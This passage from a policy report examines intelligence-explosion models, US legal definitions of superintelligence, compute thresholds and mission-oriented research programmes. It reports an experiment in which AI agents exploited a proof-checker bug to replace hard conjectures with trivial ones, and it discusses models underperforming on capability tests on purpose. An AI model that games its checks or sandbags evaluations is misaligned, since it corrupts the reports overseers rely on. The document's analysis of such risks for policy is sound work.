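| Research gets harder | Many more artificial researchers | Amplification |
| AI cannot form new concepts | Learning by interaction, large collectives | Extension |
| Nobody can grade superhuman work fast enough | AI that helps to write tests and judge answers | Amplification |
| Governments or the public force a slowdown | Economic and military competition | None of the premises, because it is a defeater |

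The grading problem has already appeared in practice. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread through the group, although some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. An AI that improves itself against a flawed test could keep raising its score long after it stops getting better.

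### Whether improvements compound

Amplification depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion.

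Economists' models replace intelligence with the efficiency of AI software, or how much work it gets out of a fixed stock of chips. Let r be the number of times that software efficiency doubles whenever cumulative research input doubles. Suppose that AI does all of the research and the stock of chips stays the same. Two effects then compete:

- The next doubling of efficiency takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much research as the last one did.
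- The same chips now do twice as much research per month.

Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> / 2, or 2<sup>1/r − 1</sup>, times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the results are:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to become 32 times as efficient | Time to become about 1,000 times as efficient |
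|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 9.9 years | 53 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.0 years | 6.3 years |

At r = 1.2, the doublings take 12 months, then 10.7, then 9.5, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take only about nine years in total, at which point efficiency would be infinite. That cannot happen, so the model must stop applying before then, probably because r falls as researchers use up the best ideas. In an early version of the argument, which Chalmers quotes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the last. In this model, that would mean research never gets harder.

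*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) expresses the same competition as an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A<sup>1−β</sup> E<sup>λ</sup>

A is the quality of the software and E is the effective amount of research labour. λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If better software only makes AI cheaper to run, E rises in proportion to A, and growth accelerates whenever λ is greater than β. With λ greater than β by 0.39, software quality has to double about 8.5 times, to roughly 360 times its starting level, before its growth rate is ten times as high. If the first doubling took a year, reaching that growth rate would take just under four years.

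### How well anyone knows r

Published estimates do not show whether r is above or below 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns from rewards) and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges are very wide and include values below 1. Epoch AI, a research group, also notes that the estimates rely on poor measures of research input and output.

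Small differences in the measured rate of algorithmic progress can change whether automated research would be expected to accelerate or slow down. Suppose cumulative research input quadruples every year, which is two doublings. If algorithms become three times as efficient over the same year, r (the number of doublings in efficiency per doubling of input) is about 0.8, and automated research would gradually slow down. If they become six times as efficient, r is about 1.3, and it would accelerate. Genewein and colleagues cite published estimates of both three and six.

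Even a single estimate of r can be hard to establish. A draft of *Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025), a defence of the explosion argument, gave r as 1.51 for software that solves linear programming problems, which are common in scheduling and logistics. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum found 1.08 in the table that the draft cited. One author replied that the intended figure was a simpler estimate of 1.66. Both agreed that the 90% interval ran from 0.82 to 2.42, so r could be above or below 1 even for this well-studied type of software.

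In the same exchange, the reader raised an objection that better data on past research could not settle. The model assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the amount of research, but the reader argued that identical copies would share the same blind spots and that science depends on people who disagree. The author replied that copies of Ava, an imagined talented researcher, could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to accept weaker candidates. The reader granted that a few copies would help in proportion to their number but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to become a "groupthink factory".

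This greatly affects the result. Suppose that doubling the number of copies multiplies useful research by 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or about 1.74, instead of 2. At r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency would then take about 2% longer than the last, and there would be no explosion. More generally, an explosion requires r multiplied by that exponent to exceed 1. Nobody has measured the exponent for a large group of AIs doing research, because no such group has yet run a laboratory.

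### Thorstad's case against an explosion

The most detailed philosophical criticism is Thorstad's (2024) *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach human level, but disputes that self-improving AI will then keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

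Fast growth often levels off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026, but it is now a little over 8 billion. Thorstad therefore objects to Chalmers's main evidence for proportionality, which is that a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average person enabled Turing to invent a computer, while the average person invented nothing important. This is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. It also concerns design ability rather than intelligence, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but unable to design a computer. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with little direct support.

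Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a pattern known as Moore's law, but keeping up that pace required researchers to increase their effort about eighteenfold.

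The r model already allows for research getting harder. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 78% more research than the last, but progress still accelerates because the amount of research done per month doubles. Semiconductors even favour an explosion on this measure, with an r of roughly 5, since transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times. Chip progress did not explode because a chip with twice as many transistors does not do the work of twice as many chip designers. If AI could do that work, better chips would add to the research effort. Genewein and colleagues add that a laboratory could multiply its artificial researchers by 18 within hours by diverting computers from other work, whereas training that many people takes years.

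Thorstad also argues that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains. But whether a gain is linear depends on the unit. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in odds. Chalmers acknowledges that any argument of this kind can succeed on one scale and fail on a logarithmic version of it. The objection is therefore strong against claims about "a thousand times more intelligent", which have no clear meaning, and weaker against claims about how much research gets done.

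Kirk-Giannini and Davidson reply to such critics by distinguishing strong and weak versions of the hypothesis. They defend the strong version with evidence on the growth of machine learning and a model of when rapid growth should occur. They also argue that the weak version is almost as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. Thorstad's arguments apply mainly to fast and sustained acceleration. At r = 0.7, AI software would still become about a thousand times more efficient in 53 years, which is roughly what Chalmers meant by "soon after".

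### Experiments, factories and the wider economy

Research also needs experiments, which adding researchers cannot always speed up. Thorstad takes his version of this point from economists led by Philippe Aghion. If a process has ten equally long parts and only nine can go faster, the whole process can never become more than ten times as fast. For example, if an AI project involved nine weeks of thinking and programming and one week of training a test model, it would still take a week with infinitely fast researchers.

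*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that the remaining week can shrink too. Better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so a test that takes a week now might take half a week after the next doubling. That would remove the fixed limit if researchers can learn what they need from tests of the same size. But Genewein and colleagues expect even purely digital researchers to need ever larger experiments, which would use up some or all of the savings.

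Physical work is harder to speed up. Making a faster chip requires a factory with equipment, materials and electricity. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Magnus Vinding argues that if a million times as many programmers appeared tomorrow, hardware and energy would soon become the bottlenecks, so the question is whether the whole economy can grow explosively. Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who described Intel as a sort of self-improving superintelligence. Intel used its chips to design better ones for decades, yet its growth slowed as it became larger.

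Intel's example shows that not every feedback loop runs away, but people remained an essential part of its loop. Vinding's argument is also stronger against an explosion in everything than against one in software alone, which could in principle happen on existing chips. If an AI became a thousand times more efficient without new factories, that would still be a very large change, though the AI probably could not then transform manufacturing or medicine as quickly.

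### How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI already contributes to its own development. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found faster ways to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of the computation in neural networks, and improved circuits for production chips. In a 2026 Anthropic experiment, copies of Claude outdid two human researchers, though on a problem that was unusually easy to score.

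Such successes do not show how much faster the field as a whole is moving. If AI makes programming ten times as fast and programming takes up half of a researcher's time, research goes only 1.8 times as fast. Researchers' own estimates are not reliable either. In a 2025 trial by the evaluation group METR, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random selection of them. They took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, and the slowdown is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. The programmers' misjudgment is more relevant, because many later figures, including those from METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, rely on self-reports.

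*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls for surveys and field experiments inside the leading laboratories to improve estimates of the key parameters. An experiment could give similar teams different amounts of AI help or computing power and compare what they discover. Companies already have the data to do this, but they have commercial reasons not to publish the results.

### What a policymaker may assume

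The safest assumption is that whatever the best AI systems can do today will be cheap and widely available within about a decade. This would take some further progress in chips and algorithms but no new breakthrough, and it would happen even if AI turns out to be what some call a "normal technology", no more disruptive than the internet. Plans that depend on only a few organisations having today's abilities will therefore not last.

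The claims that AI can match human intelligence and that it can then be improved beyond that level are well supported. There is no known barrier at human level, most surveyed experts expect machines to reach it, and people can keep improving the method that now seems likely to get there. A government could reasonably plan for AI that outperforms the best individuals at most intellectual work, while treating any particular date as a guess.

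Most of the disagreement is about amplification, especially its speed. Superintelligence some decades after human-level AI requires only that progress continue, even if it keeps slowing. Superintelligence within a few years requires r to be above 1, copies to be nearly as useful as new colleagues, and experiments to shrink along with everything else. Each of these conditions is plausible but none is established, so a policy that would be disastrous if an explosion happened, or if it didn't, is a gamble on quantities nobody has measured well. Officials could at least ask laboratories to report whether each doubling of software efficiency is taking less time than the last with the same staff and chips. Shorter doubling times would be early evidence of acceleration, available before anyone had to agree on what counts as superintelligence.

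Governments can cause defeaters, unlike the other obstacles to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers thinks the most likely reason an intelligence explosion would not happen is that people, or the machines themselves, choose not to bring it about. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not try to prevent human-level AI or anything beyond it, because a foreign power might then build it first.

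## How laws and official orders define superintelligence

A legal definition of superintelligence needs to be more precise than a research definition because it may decide who loses a contract or goes to prison. Three American texts define the term: an executive order that President Trump signed in September 2026 and two bills that Congress has not passed. The order's definition covers almost all AI, including very simple software. Both bills set the threshold at roughly human level, which most researchers would call AGI.

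### The executive order

The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), Executive Order 14434, changes the name used in federal agencies' letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Wiley explains in its alert that the change applies only where the law permits, and that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their old wording. An agency that runs a programme Congress created under the old name will therefore often need both terms.

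The name "super intelligence" became policy about a week after Trump proposed it in a speech. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he first proposed it at the UN General Assembly, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order cites no other consultation. The pages that Trump posted carried his signature and those of six technology executives, including Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI.

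The order's stated reason for the new name is that the most advanced systems now "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". A White House fact sheet adds that the old name implies that the tools merely copy human thinking. That is debatable, since "artificial" can also mean man-made, as in artificial light, which is real light. The bigger problem is that the stated reason applies to a handful of frontier systems, while the definition covers everything that federal law already calls AI.

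That existing definition, in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, requires a system that predicts, recommends or decides to also perceive an environment through its inputs, build a model of it by automated analysis, and use the model to work out options. It sets no standard of performance, so a program that forecasts the weather badly and one that proves theorems both qualify as a "Super Intelligence".

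The order treats this definition as temporary. It gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to submit proposed legislation with a federal definition of super intelligence and any changes to the statutory definition of AI. News outlets do not seem to have reported a proposal by early December, although Kratsios could have submitted one without publishing it.

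If Kratsios keeps the broad definition, Congress will need another term for machines that far exceed human ability, but if he proposes a narrow one, agencies will need another name for ordinary software, which the order has just told them to call SI. Wiley expects the proposal to affect the CHIPS and Science Act and the laws behind federal AI research and standards. If a narrowly defined "SI" replaced "AI" throughout those laws, they could leave out, for example, a simple program that spots crop disease in photographs.

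### Agencies, California and Congress

Within a week of the order, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) calls it a task force and credits it with new guidance on how companies should comply with AI rules. But the announcement Giella links to is from the Justice Department and refers to that department's own task force, so there may be two bodies with nearly the same name. Either way, guidance on corporate compliance has little to do with superintelligence as Bostrom defined it.

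Agencies have mostly complied, but unevenly. The State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the AI supply chain, calls it the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance super intelligence for science, and six of the 12 Office of Science projects on its list have "AI" in their names. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary technical standards, retitled its main AI page "Super intelligence" the day after the order, but the page's menu still leads to the "AI Risk Management Framework".

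Some of this is probably not disobedience, because the order exempts documents that agencies had already issued, and researchers may have named their projects months earlier. But Giella reports that Trump called anyone who still says "artificial intelligence" the enemy. Trump has also said that the technology "might be too super" at times and needs some care, which is closer to how researchers use the word.

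The difference in terms causes practical problems for people who deal with several governments at once. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for a privacy professionals' association, notes that organisations will see "SI" in federal documents while state laws, contracts and suppliers' questionnaires still use "AI". Suppose a hospital manager has to state on a federal form whether the hospital uses super intelligence. A manager who knows the term from books would answer no, but under the order's definition the answer is yes if the hospital has software that predicts which patients will miss appointments.

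Governor Gavin Newsom of California responded on 30 September by ordering state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence", whatever "rebranded or different terminology" the federal government adopts. Giella describes this as a direct contradiction of Trump's order. The two orders do contradict each other on terminology, but they do not conflict legally, because Trump's binds federal agencies and Newsom's binds California's.

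Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, objected on different grounds. He guaranteed that from 2027 Congress would not use "SI" for artificial intelligence, except to refer to a leading language model that had reached "the high bar of super intelligence" or come "close to" it. Lieu wants to reserve the term for what researchers mean by it, which seems sensible. But "close to" is vague, and a superintelligence need not be a language model.

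Giella notes that the industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word, while the order uses two capitalised words. The spelling does not reliably distinguish the two meanings, because Newsweek's headline and the summary of Dickey's analysis both use the single word for the government's term. The two terms also sound the same in speech.

### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, or S. 2938, takes the word more seriously. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it exactly a year before Trump signed the order. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that exhibits, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", all of three characteristics:

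1. It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks", including decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour.
3. It can potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control, posing "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

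The senators' definition is wider than Bostrom's because a machine only has to match people, and only in most domains. It is narrower because the machine must also be dangerous and potentially able to change itself. Bostrom would count a system that outperformed every living scientist as a superintelligence, but the senators would exclude it if it could not alter its own workings or posed no serious risk.

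The definition in S. 2938 can be vague because the bill does not forbid superintelligence. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy to help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the programme would have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization", but the government would not have to adopt them.

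The duties that carry penalties would instead apply to any company that developed an "advanced" system, meaning one that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. The company would have to take part and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and weights (the numerical settings a model learns in training). A company that refused, or that released a system without taking part, would pay at least $1 million a day.

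Other definitions in the bill are loose in the same way. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that covers a chatbot that writes 300 words when its operator asked for 200. Such a broad definition would do little harm in a programme that collects data about incidents, but it would be alarming in a criminal law.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

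Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar did write a criminal law. As Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarise it, no person or entity could develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, which means a system that meets either of two conditions:

- It does cognitive work at least as well as people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or "can easily be modified to" do so.
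- It is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, a punishment Sanders and Casar compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) calls this agency the Department of Artificial Intelligence. The agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

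The second condition covers a case that S. 2938 leaves out. An AI that was good at little except attacking power grids would not meet the bill's "most domains" requirement, however dangerous it was. It could still count as superintelligence under the ban because of the harm it could do to a country.

### A spam filter, a Go program and a leading model

The definitions differ widely when applied to an email filter that learns from messages people have marked as junk, a superhuman Go program, and a leading general model of late 2026.

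| Clause | Spam filter | Go program | Leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive order:** predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **S. 2938:** long autonomous work in open-ended environments | No | No | Probably |
| **S. 2938:** matches people in most domains or tasks | No | No | Disputed |
| **S. 2938:** could modify itself and escape control, with unprecedented risk | No | No | Disputed |
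| **S. 2938, all three** | **No** | **No** | **Uncertain** |
| **Ban:** matches people in a broad range of domains or tasks | No | No | Probably |
| **Ban:** able to disempower humanity | No | No | Probably not |
| **Ban, either one** | **No** | **No** | **Probably** |

The spam filter easily meets the order's definition. People set its objective, it predicts whether a message is junk, and its decision changes an inbox, which is a virtual environment. The Go program also meets the definition, since it chooses moves on a virtual board. An older filter that only blocks a handwritten list of addresses might not, because it doesn't build a model through automated analysis.

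The filter fails the first two requirements of S. 2938 because it does only one narrow job, though it runs for years without help. It changes itself as it learns, but not in a way that threatens human control. The Go program is far better than any person at Go, and the same learning method can master chess, but even a program that played every board game would fall far short of covering most domains.

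The leading model is harder to classify. Current systems can work on large software projects for days, which probably satisfies the first requirement. Whether they match people in most domains depends on which domains count and which people they have to match, and the bill doesn't specify either.

A prosecutor and a defence lawyer could reasonably disagree about whether current models meet the third requirement. Developers normally freeze a model after training, so it cannot simply rewrite itself. But AI agents have already run experiments to improve the training of other models, and giving a model access to its own training code need not be difficult. The clause also covers a model that *potentially* has an ability that *could plausibly* defeat oversight, even if somebody would first have to modify the model.

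The ban's second condition is the hardest to apply. No AI has shown that it could overthrow a government. Undermining one would take much less, and a flood of forged documents might arguably do it. But the summary presents undermining a government as one way of disempowering humanity, so a court would probably expect something on that scale.

### Small words with large effects

The change from "all" to "either" makes a big difference even when each requirement is equally likely to be met. Suppose an official thinks a model has a 60% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others. The chance of meeting all three parts of S. 2938 is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. The chance of meeting at least one of the ban's two conditions is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. In reality the requirements are related, because a highly capable system is more likely to meet several of them, and this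 brings the two figures closer together.

"Most" implies more than half. GPT-5 earned full marks in two of the ten domains in *A Definition of AGI* (mathematics, and reading and writing). A successor that also earned full marks in general knowledge and reasoning would still fail a test that required full marks in most domains. It could easily pass a test that required them in "a broad range", since those four domains cover much of what an office worker does.

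Both bills refer to "domains or tasks", so whoever applies the definition must also choose which to count. The same four domains could account for 70% of the tasks on a list drawn from office jobs, so a model could fail a test that counts domains but pass one that counts tasks.

The phrase "can easily be modified to" makes restrictions on a model irrelevant if they are easy to undo. Without it, a company could train a highly capable model to refuse certain requests, or release it without internet access, and argue that the product was harmless, even though anyone who removed the restriction would have the full system.

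A definition that includes systems easily modified into superintelligence could also cover a spam filter. Some companies now sort email by giving a general model a short instruction to label junk. Deleting the instruction is a very easy modification that leaves the general model, so if that model counts as superintelligence, the filter does too.

The phrase also makes a system's legal status depend on what other people know. If a researcher published a cheap way to give models a reliable long-term memory, models that were legal the day before might become easy to modify into illegal ones, although their developers had changed nothing. A sensible law would give developers time to respond, which a definition alone cannot do.

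### Whether the ban covers existing AI

In November 2026 the magazine Reason claimed in a headline that the ban "Would Criminalize Today's AI". That is a fair reading of the first condition's wording. The best models match or exceed most people at mathematics, programming, translation and general knowledge, which is a broad range by ordinary standards. A system doesn't have to be autonomous, modify itself or be dangerous to meet the condition. Reason also reports that the bill outlaws systems with certain "precursor" traits, so it would cover some AI that falls short of superintelligence.

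If the reading is right, the new department would have to supervise the destruction of models that people use at work every day, and their developers would risk prison if they continued.

Sanders and Casar could reply by pointing to the structure of the bill. It bans superintelligence permanently but pauses the development of advanced AI only until the new agency has rules in place. The agency would then monitor frontier systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from them. These provisions would make no sense if every frontier system were already illegal. American courts generally try to read a law so that each part has some effect, and a court that did so here would conclude that superintelligence means something beyond today's advanced AI.

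This reply would probably keep most developers out of prison, but it leaves unclear which systems are illegal. A company planning its next model could infer only that the threshold is somewhere above current models. That is a serious weakness in a criminal law, because American courts can strike one down if it fails to give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids. Requiring a system to far exceed human performance, instead of matching it, would remove much of the overlap with existing AI and make the definition consistent with the bill's title.

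Reason reports that in November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would avoid comparing machines with people, but it would still need to define recursive self-improvement. AI already helps to design chips and training methods, so someone would have to decide how much human involvement makes it a tool rather than a self-improving system.

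### Training compute as a proxy

Speed limits show why lawyers like measurable proxies. They are meant to prevent dangerous driving, but they regulate speed because a driver can read a speedometer and a court can trust a camera. The limits penalize some safe drivers and miss some dangerous ones, and most countries accept these errors for the sake of a clear rule.

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, plays the same role in S. 2938. A company can work it out before it starts. If it has 20,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and keeps them 40% busy, it gets 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> useful operations a second. It would reach the bill's threshold after:

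10<sup>26</sup> / (8 × 10<sup>18</sup>) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

An inspector could check a reported amount of computing against the number of chips and the electricity bill, but there is no similar way to calculate in advance whether a model will match people in most domains.

A fixed computation threshold goes out of date. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. At that rate, over the seven years of the testing programme in S. 2938, the computation needed to train a given model would fall by a factor of 2,187, from 10<sup>26</sup> operations to about 4.6 × 10<sup>22</sup>. The same 20,000 chips could then train it in about an hour and a half. Progress may well slow before then, but even three years at this pace would divide the requirement by 27.

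Genewein and colleagues' figures for spending and chip performance imply that the physical computing power used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of about 3.75 each year. A computing-power threshold that at first covers only the most advanced models would soon cover many unremarkable ones, while missing small models as capable as those it was written for.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of an advanced system, but the change takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. This stops officials from extending a law that carries large fines on their own. It also means that every correction needs much the same political effort as a new law. The bill also requires the Secretary to recommend ways for regulation to keep up with more efficient algorithms, and to update those recommendations every year.

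Companies could also avoid the threshold by splitting the computation among several models. A developer might train three specialised models with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations each and write a program that sends every question to the right one. The total would be 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but no single model would exceed the limit. The bill counts a "model, program, or tool" as a system, so a regulator could argue that the program and the three models form one system, while the developer would argue that each model is a separate system.

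Another company could train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation, and get much of the large model's ability with far less computation. Or it could stay below the threshold in training and have the model use more computation when people use it. Both are also ordinary ways to save money, so not all of this would be deliberate evasion.

### Lists of capabilities

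Lists of dangerous capabilities come closer to what legislators worry about. S. 2938 requires a report on self-replication, deception, potential use as a weapon, and the automation of AI research. Sanders and Casar include subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks among the capabilities that a regulator should order to be removed. A small model with one of these abilities would be covered even if little computation had gone into it.

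Some of these abilities are hard to separate from useful ones. A security firm hired to break into a company's network may use the same methods as a criminal. The difference is that the firm has the company's permission, which is not a property of the model. A model that can find serious flaws in Linux can help to repair or exploit them. A regulator could remove the skill altogether, which would make defenders' work harder, or restrict who may use it.

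Lists of dangers also become outdated, because they include only what people had thought of when writing them. A list from 2015 might have included self-driving weapons but omitted chatbots that write convincing malware. The tests for each item can also become too easy to reveal differences between strong models.

Gaming is a bigger problem for capability tests than for compute thresholds, because the model being tested can affect the result. A company could train its model on questions like those in the test, submit a version without the tools that customers will get, or teach the model to do badly on purpose. The model might also do badly on purpose without being taught to, and S. 2938 counts hiding true capabilities as "scheming behavior". The bill provides for blind evaluations, outside assessors and testers as skilled as sophisticated attackers. These would help, but a test that finds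 an ability will always be better evidence than one that doesn't, since a model that shows an ability certainly has it.

Capability tests also come late. If developing a superintelligence is a crime, a test on the finished model can only show that its developer has already broken the law. A compute threshold can trigger scrutiny before training begins. It therefore makes sense to use compute to decide which systems to examine and capabilities to decide what to do about them, which is roughly how S. 2938 works. The examiners would still miss any dangerous model trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and such models become easier to build each year as algorithms improve.

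## What national programmes have aimed at

A national programme's target determines which projects get money, what counts as progress and when to stop. It also shows other countries what the government is trying to do, which can attract allies or start a race. Most national AI programmes have targets, but superintelligence is hardly ever one of them, even in the United States, where official documents now use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general.

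### Four tests of a target

In 1961 President John F. Kennedy proposed landing a man on the moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. Engineers could reject any project that did not help to get people there and back. Managers could measure their progress against the deadline, and anyone with a television could see whether the landing had succeeded.

The economist Mariana Mazzucato uses Apollo as a model for public research. Her *Mission-Oriented Research & Innovation in the European Union* (2018) recommends targets that a programme either meets or doesn't, like the moon landing, or that include a number, like a percentage cut in carbon emissions. She would release money as a programme reaches its milestones and let governments end a programme whose target stays out of reach.

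In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), another economist, Richard Nelson, asked why a country that could put people on the moon could not provide safety, health and good schools for many of its citizens. *Can a Moonshot Fix Poverty After All?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that part of his answer was that the people working on the moon landing largely agreed on what they wanted, had a decent idea of how to do it, and could easily see what worked. People trying to end urban poverty had none of these advantages.

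These arguments suggest four tests for a target:

1. People who disagree about the programme can still agree on whether it has reached the target.
2. Experts know a route to the target, or at least know of nothing fundamental in the way.
3. Reaching the target would achieve what the government wants, and most of those who pay for it want the same thing.
4. The target has a date.

Experts can know that a target is reachable without knowing which design will work best, so Mazzucato's advice that a mission should be open to several solutions need not conflict with the second test. Logsdon (1970), in *The Apollo Decision and Its Lessons for Policy-Makers*, points out that the moon landing required no technological breakthroughs, only extensions of what engineers were already building or studying. He would reserve such commitments for objectives that experts are fairly confident people can achieve.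 On his account, ending racial prejudice would be a poor candidate.

Nelson (2002) argues in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* that know-how advances fastest where people can run well-defined experiments and get clear results. Sailors could use lime juice against scurvy long before anyone discovered vitamins, because lime juice is a well-defined substance and its effect was plain. By contrast, teaching methods that succeed in one school often fail in another, and it can take years to learn whether the benefits last.

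Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz later wrote three rules for deciding when research is likely to solve a social problem. Hill's *Three rules for technological fixes* lists them: the technology must embody most of the link between cause and effect, people must be able to judge its effects by fairly uncontroversial criteria, and the research should improve a standardised technical core that already exists. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* explains that vaccines satisfy these rules but reading lessons do not. AI research does well on the third rule, since companies keep improving much the same kind of neural network and can quickly test each version. The second rule is harder to satisfy if the aim is superintelligence, because researchers disagree about which tests would show that a system is superintelligent.

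A target can be easy to verify and still serve its purpose badly. Mazzucato praises Germany's energy transition for its clear targets, including an end to nuclear power by 2022. Germany nearly met that deadline, closing its last reactors in April 2023. But she describes the challenge as reducing carbon emissions, and nuclear plants emit very little carbon, so closing them did not directly help. Many Germans wanted the reactors closed for other reasons, which makes it harder to say whether the policy succeeded.

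Governments can easily set target dates and then move them. *Seven reasons why mission-oriented innovation policies seldom work in practice* (Henrekson, Sandström and Stenkula, 2024) cites an American mission to end homelessness that had more money and political consensus. Officials kept postponing and revising its goals, and homelessness hardly changed. A target date is most useful when missing it has a consequence, such as losing the next stage of funding.

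### The bomb and the moon

The Manhattan Project, which ran from 1942 to 1946, had a simple target, a working atomic bomb. It cost $2.2 billion, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2009 comparison, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. That was about fifteen times the original estimate of $148 million. Congress hardly questioned the increase. In February 1944 its leaders gave the War Department virtually unlimited funding for a project they knew almost nothing about.

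The route to a bomb was less certain than Logsdon's rule would allow. Physicists achieved the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in December 1942, the same month that President Franklin Roosevelt gave final approval for the bomb. The Manhattan Project's managers did not know which way of making fuel would work, so they built plants for both uranium and plutonium. The project shows that a government can succeed without a well-established route if it will pay for several at once and risk losing all the money. Roosevelt had reason to take that risk because the country was at war and scientists feared that Germany might build a bomb first.

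The threat of a German bomb disappeared before the Manhattan Project finished. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its own attempt. Nearly everyone else carried on, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, because the project's goal was to build a bomb rather than to be safe from a German one.

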